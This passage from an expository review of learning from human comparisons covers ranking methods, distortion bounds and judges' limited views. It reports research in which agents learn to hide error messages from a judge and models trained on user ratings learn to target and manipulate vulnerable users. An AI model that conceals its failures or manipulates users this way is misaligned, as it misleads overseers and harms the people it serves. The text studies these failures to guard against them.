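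Zhang and colleagues rank complete trajectories through a knockout tournament. The judge first compares each trajectory with one that the model produced by always choosing its most likely next word. These results set the seeding, so that the best trajectories don't meet early. A group of 16 needs 30 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. They report that the rankings are nearly as accurate as those from all pairs, and that the trained agents clearly outperform agents trained on scores. This supports using comparisons rather than a noisy judge's scores, but it doesn't show that comparisons can match a true reward.

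Ranking also discards how much better one trajectory is than another. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on this tournament, always gives the best of five trajectories a reward of 1 and the others 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If all five were equally good, random verdicts would still spread their rewards from 0 to 1 and produce a full-sized update. Ranking can reduce the noise in a judge's scores, but it doesn't identify groups with nothing to learn from.

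Ratings do better when they are reliable. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a rating-based method matched or beat three comparison-based methods on all six simulated control tasks tested. Each method had the same number of labels, although a comparison requires a judge to watch two clips and a rating only one. However, the labels came from the true reward, so the simulated raters had none of the inconsistency that makes people's ratings hard to use. Comparisons also had mixed results against numerical rewards in Yu's experiments, described earlier.

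### Newer models, explicit rewards

Two papers from October 2026 use current models for tasks much like those of Shani and colleagues, but train them on explicit rewards. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller bargains over up to ten terms with a buyer played by another language model. At the end, the seller receives its utility from the deal, or a fixed penalty if there is no deal, with small deductions for malformed turns and for dragging out the negotiation. Replacing that final number with a judgment of which of two negotiations went better would repeat the Car Dealer test with a much stronger model. The experiment would also need more than one training run per setting, which is all the paper uses.

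*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor with 4 billion parameters and, unlike Education Dialogue, measures what students learn. Training raised the students' gain on new problems from 0.10 to 0.25. When the researchers removed a set of yes-or-no conditions from the reward, the gain was still 0.23, but the rate at which the tutor leaked answers rose from 31% to 61%, and its rating for teaching quality fell from 3.66 to 2.80. A reward based only on learning gains would have scored the two tutors almost equally, but a judge who read transcripts from both could have seen which one leaked answers more often.

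## What can comparisons not reveal about the people who make them?

Comparisons of conversations don't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's, what a judge missed, how she reached her decision, or whether the conversation changed what she wanted. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't provide this information and only makes the trainer more certain of an answer that may be wrong.

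### How much each person cares

Suppose 60% of students would gain 1 point from a brisk lesson rather than a slow one, and the other 40% would gain 10 points from the slow one. If every student votes for the lesson that helps them more, the brisk lesson wins 60% of comparisons. But the average gain across all students is 0.6 points from the brisk lesson and 4 points from the slow one.

Errors can reveal how much people care, as they do with a single judge, but only when the choice is hard for some of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, students with a 1-point preference for the brisk lesson choose it only 73% of the time, and the others almost never choose it, so the brisk lesson wins 44% of comparisons. If every preference were three times as strong, the first group would choose it 95% of the time, and it would win 57%.

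*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion she had in mind. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

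They prove that when every pair of alternatives is equally common, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the alternatives by Borda count. An alternative's Borda count, named after an old voting rule, is its average probability of beating the others. This is the uniform case of Munos and colleagues' result that a fitted reward ranks replies by their win rate against the policy that supplied the data.

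One can also calculate a lesson's Borda count by averaging its percentile in each person's ranking of all the lessons. A lesson at the top of someone's list counts the same whether it changes her life or she only slightly prefers it to the rest.

The fitted reward can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose three lessons have these values for two groups of students.

| | Lesson A | Lesson B | Lesson C |
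|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of students | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 49% of students | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A beats each of the others 51% of the time, and B always beats C, so the majority in each pair prefers the lesson with the higher average. But the fitted reward ranks B first because B beats C so consistently, as in the earlier example with nearly the same win rates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this failure to choose an option that beats every other as a defect that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule.

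Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If a rater's favourite is the friendly lesson and its main rival is the thorough one, she can help her favourite by voting for brief lessons over thorough ones, even if she prefers the thorough ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks alternatives by average utility if each alternative's value varies across people independently and with the same distribution around its average. The students in the examples break this assumption because some have much more at stake in one lesson than in the others. In general, no algorithm that produces a single ranking from pooled comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

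### How bad can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the ratio

(best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve) / (average utility of the policy the method produces),

in the worst case over all possible populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost.

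In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each alternative and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic curve. Here β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. (It is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

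To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons don't reveal which lesson is best on average. With β = 5, suppose 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special lesson and 0 from all the others. The remaining 97.5% get 0.01 from every lesson except the special one, which gives them 0. The first group nearly always votes for the special lesson, while the second votes against it slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every lesson wins half its comparisons, even though the special lesson has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others.

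The Nash equilibrium achieves this limit exactly. It wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use this win rate, and two straight lines that bound the logistic curve, to show that the equilibrium's average utility is at least 1/D of that policy's. A fitted reward has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the Nash equilibrium's distortion.

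| β | Chance of choosing correctly when the gap is 1 | Distortion of the Nash equilibrium | Upper bound for a fitted reward without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the Nash guarantee stays the same, but a fitted reward's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β = 10 and there are three lessons, A, B and C. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which the reference policy almost never gives. For 3 users in 10,000, B is worth 1 and the other lessons are worth nothing. For everyone else, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth nothing. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B wins 3.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the 3 users who value it, while A wins 2.7 times. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, although A's average utility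 is over 300 times B's. The policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to give C, so it gives B.

This example needs an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how bad a fitted reward can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to common practice. Distortion also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. If every utility rose by the same amount, the ratio would move towards 1, although nobody's choices would change.

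Still, the result is a strong argument for the Nash equilibrium, and a surprising one, because the equilibrium's critics object that counting wins ignores how much people care. The proof requires only that the allowed policies form a closed set and that any mixture of them is also allowed. It should therefore extend to policies for whole conversations, provided that the raters did not take part in the conversations.

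### Finding out who cares, and how much

Recording who made each comparison helps most when the model can treat people differently. In the example of brisk and slow lessons, a tutor who knew each student's group would produce an average gain of 4.6 points, more than any single lesson could. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm, GLHF, that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, such as beginners, adults and people with dyslexia. It needs one comparison per user and achieves the distortion limit D for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

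They tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single Nash policy. The main difficulty is finding enough members of small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the trainer needs about a hundred times as many users in total as for the whole population. The model must also be given each user's groups when it responds to her, which may require information she would rather not give. If the groups are unrelated to what people want, the limit stays at D.

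A trainer could instead collect many comparisons from each person and estimate her utilities separately. But this requires independent judgments, and one person can rarely judge the same pair independently more than once. The estimates would also be scaled by each rater's reliability. A careless rater with strong feelings can give the same answers as a careful one with weak feelings.

Asking labelers how strongly they prefer a response is more direct. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer per pair than only choosing the better response. A plain comparison would record each of the following pairs as one win. In one, the worse response was only an error code, and the labeler would have paid 6.34 for the better one. In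 the other, both responses explained what a nuclear family is, and the labeler would have paid 0.13 for the better one.

A model trained on the amounts labelers said they would pay predicted new amounts with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained only on their choices. This is evidence that the amounts aren't just noise, though the first model had an advantage in this test because it was trained to predict payments. The amounts are also hypothetical, since the labelers paid nothing.

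The method compares improvements better than it compares people. Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy only the developer's preference. They suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put labelers on a common scale, but this removes any difference in how much the labelers care overall. Without the division, rich people would count for more, and the students who need the Pell Grant could offer the least for information about it.

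It takes less work to look for signs of disagreement in the comparisons themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two together. The lower combined figure allowed the method to detect the mixture without labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

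They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. With one version of the method, scoring each answer by the bottom of its range lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This needs no extra labels, but it only shows where people disagree, not whether the minority has more at stake. Avoiding every response that divides people could also remove the Pell Grant advice.

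### What the judge did not see

A judge who reads a whole transcript may still miss much of what happened. She can't see whether a student who wrote "I get it now" really did, or what a chatbot found when it searched the web. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such a judge. In their model, she forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then compares the two trajectories' average utilities under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry errors. A trainer who ignores her limited view fits a reward for how good a trajectory looks, and more comparisons only make that fit more exact.

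In their main example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and the judge reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. The following values are made up for illustration:

- A successful installation of the second program is worth 6.
- Not attempting it is worth 0.
- A failure with a visible error is worth −3.
- A failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

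The installation works half the time, and a success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. When the log doesn't mention the program, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. She therefore values that log at −1, higher than a visible failure.

| What the agent does | True average | Average as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
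| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide its errors unless the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 60%. Above that threshold, the silent log would look worse to the judge than a visible failure.

A judge who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In the other example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the user finds tiresome to read. If the judge assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log every time. A tutor could similarly keep quizzing a student long after she has understood, so that her progress shows in the transcript.

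Lang and colleagues define these failures by comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the judge overestimates the trained policy's results by more on average, and the policy looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the judge underestimates the trained policy's results by less on average, but the policy's true results are worse.

They prove that if each trajectory always looks the same to the judge, and the policy that looks best is not a policy that is best, then it must show at least one of these failures. The argument starts from an identity:

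apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. The difference must come from the last two terms, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. The same problem affects DPO.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive. Training favours hiding errors simply because trajectories with hidden errors win more comparisons.

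### When can the trainer correct for it?

If the trainer knows exactly what the judge believes after each observation, the trainer can fit rewards to those beliefs instead of assuming that she saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then determine the utilities of trajectories, except for the usual constant and any change that rewards for individual states could produce without altering the judge's average utility for anything she might observe. If no such change exists, only the constant remains unknown, and the trainer can find the best policy.

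Such changes exist in the example of hidden errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the comparisons determine only the judge's average value over the two cases. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, a value of 6 for both fits her choices as well as 100 when the agent hid errors and −88 when it didn't. A trainer who fit the second pair of values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the judge. This ambiguity is therefore more harmful than potential shaping.

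In the detailed log example, the ambiguity disappears, and a trainer who knows the judge's beliefs can recover the right policy. Lang and colleagues also prove that in such cases a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred utilities. They tested the correction with a simulated judge on four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case.

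The correction is hard to use with real people, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the judge's expectations about the features she cares about. They also mention mixing a few judgments based on full information, which are hard to get, with many easier ones. For a tutor, full information might include the student's score on a test a week later. Students would have to come back for the test, so a trainer could collect scores for only a small share of lessons. Even those scores could show whether lessons that look good teach less than they seem to.

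### Judging results or judging decisions

Two judges who see the same lesson and want the same things can still disagree if one judges how the lesson turned out and the other judges whether the tutor made good decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls the first criterion "partial return" (the total reward collected) and the second "regret".

The difference matters most when luck plays a large part. In the earlier example, tutor B's hard opening succeeds with four students in five but lowers average utility by 1.2. A judge who goes by results prefers B's lessons 58.5% of the time. A judge who goes by regret, and knows how often the opening fails, marks it down by 1.2 even when the student enjoyed it. She prefers B's lessons only 23% of the time, so her judgments lead the trainer to the better tutor without any correction for luck.

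The paper gives a starker case with judges who never err. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10, so the risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. As in earlier examples, a judge who goes by results gives the same verdicts whether or not it does, preferring the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss. A judge who goes by regret prefers the risky action even when it loses if the win is worth 11. If the win is worth 9, that judge prefers the safe action even when the risky one wins.

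Another of the paper's counterexamples, which involves no luck, can be put in terms of a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot loses 2 points for ending a conversation abruptly, while finishing properly takes two turns, which lose 0.9 points each in one case and 1.1 each in another. A judge who never errs and compares single turns by their points rates the abrupt ending worst in both cases. But finishing properly loses 1.8 points in total in the first case and 2.2 in the second, so the abrupt ending is the better choice there. Comparing whole conversations would again show which choice is better.

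The researchers tested which model describes people better by asking participants to compare short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost a point or two for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Participants first learned these values, expressed in dollars, and practised driving the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

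The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave them about 54%. Both probabilities are low, partly because the data include answers of "same", which neither model can predict well. When the researchers trained policies on small samples of the data, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return did, but with larger samples both models led to nearly optimal driving.

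These results don't show how people judge conversations. The grid was fully predictable, so the study couldn't test how people treat luck. A trainer could test this by showing judges two lessons with identical tutor replies, where one student responded well and the other badly. A judge who looks only at the tutor's decisions should have no preference between them. The paper suggests that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question may influence which they do, so instructions might be a simple remedy. But judging decisions well takes expertise, because the judge has to know what a better tutor would have done.

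### Do judges apply the same standard throughout?

Judges may also change their standards as they work. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined scores from 50 people who watched agents learn three video games for five to ten minutes each. The same person often gave similar behaviour very different scores, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. Their evidence consists of plots, which show that the scores were inconsistent but don't clearly show whether the cause was changing standards or lapses of attention.

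Their remedy is to compare only scores given within about five seconds of each other and to treat small differences as ties. Combining reward models from many people helped further. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained directly on the scores, and in the harder games they also beat agents trained on a reward designed by experts.

Comparing whole conversations avoids part of the problem of a judge's standards changing over time, because she considers both conversations at about the same time and any increase in strictness applies to both. But if she rewards patience at the start of the week and accuracy by the end, the trainer still combines two standards into one reward. Showing her some of the same pairs again would reveal this change. Repeating one pair in twenty adds only 5% to the reading, though a judge who remembers her earlier answer will seem more consistent than she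 is.

The weight people give to endings is harder to measure. In Smith and colleagues' short chats, later replies predicted the overall rating better than earlier ones. In the delivery study, people cared about where a clip left the van as well as the points it had collected. Since the van has to drive on after the clip ends, this is sensible and isn't evidence of a bias. Neither study shows how much endings count in a fifty-turn conversation.

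Comparisons alone can't distinguish a bias towards endings from a real preference for good endings. Suppose one lesson earns 1 point on each of its first four turns and 0 on the last, and another earns nothing on its first three turns, 1 on the fourth and 2 on the last. The first lesson has the higher total, 4 to 3. A judge whose bias makes her count the last turn double prefers the second, 5 to 4. She makes the same choices as a judge for whom a good ending really is worth twice as much. To tell them apart, a trainer would need another kind of evidence, such as notes the judge made during each turn or a second verdict after she had reread the early parts. Either would make each comparison take longer.

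### When the conversation changes what people want

A conversation can also change the judge's preferences, which were so far assumed to be fixed. Suppose a student wants to understand fractions, and values a lesson of explanations at 2 and a lesson of exam tricks at 1. A tutor persuades her that only marks matter, and she now values the tricks at 3. If she judges the lesson afterwards, persuading her and teaching tricks scores 3, while explaining without persuading her scores 2. The tricks lesson therefore gets the higher score, although it was worth less than the explanations by her original preferences.

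*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to cover such cases. Its Dynamic Reward MDP has one reward function for each set of preferences θ that a person might have, so the value of an event can depend on θ. The model's actions can influence which θ the person ends up with. The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

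The formal model makes explicit that someone must still choose which of the student's preferences to score by. Scoring every lesson by her original preferences would stop the tutor from gaining by persuasion, but it would also give no credit to a tutor who taught her to enjoy mathematics, which most people would call good teaching. Scoring by her later preferences would credit that teaching but would also reward persuasion. A trainer could require approval under both, but this would rule out some valuable changes as well as harmful ones.

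Experiments suggest that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

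This would be hard to notice. If 2% of conversations are manipulative, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of missing all of them. Manipulating those users can also raise the average rating, because they approve. Williams and Carroll are cautious about two remedies, further safety training and using a language model to filter out bad conversations. The users in the experiment were simulated, so it doesn't show how often real people would respond this way. They also gave ratings rather than comparisons, but comparisons would have the same weakness if a manipulated user preferred the conversation that had manipulated her.

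Having an outside judge compare the transcripts is a partial safeguard, because the judge hasn't spent an hour talking to the tutor. But the judge may still find the tutor's arguments persuasive, and knows less than the student about what the student wanted. Asking the student about her goals before the lesson would give the judge a record to compare with the result. This takes a few questions per lesson, though people can't always say in advance what they will come to value.

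Judging later can also help. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judge it. Across three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, training on these judgments gave users higher actual utility than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. Simulation is quicker than waiting for real consequences, but it depends on accurate predictions, and according to the paper, a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects.

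Hindsight works best when the user was wrong about the facts. Someone who bought the wrong product on a chatbot's advice can see the mistake once she has used it. Hindsight works less well when the conversation changed the user's values. A student whose lesson with a tutor left her caring only about marks may still approve of the lesson a year later, and her approval won't show whether the tutor educated or manipulated her.
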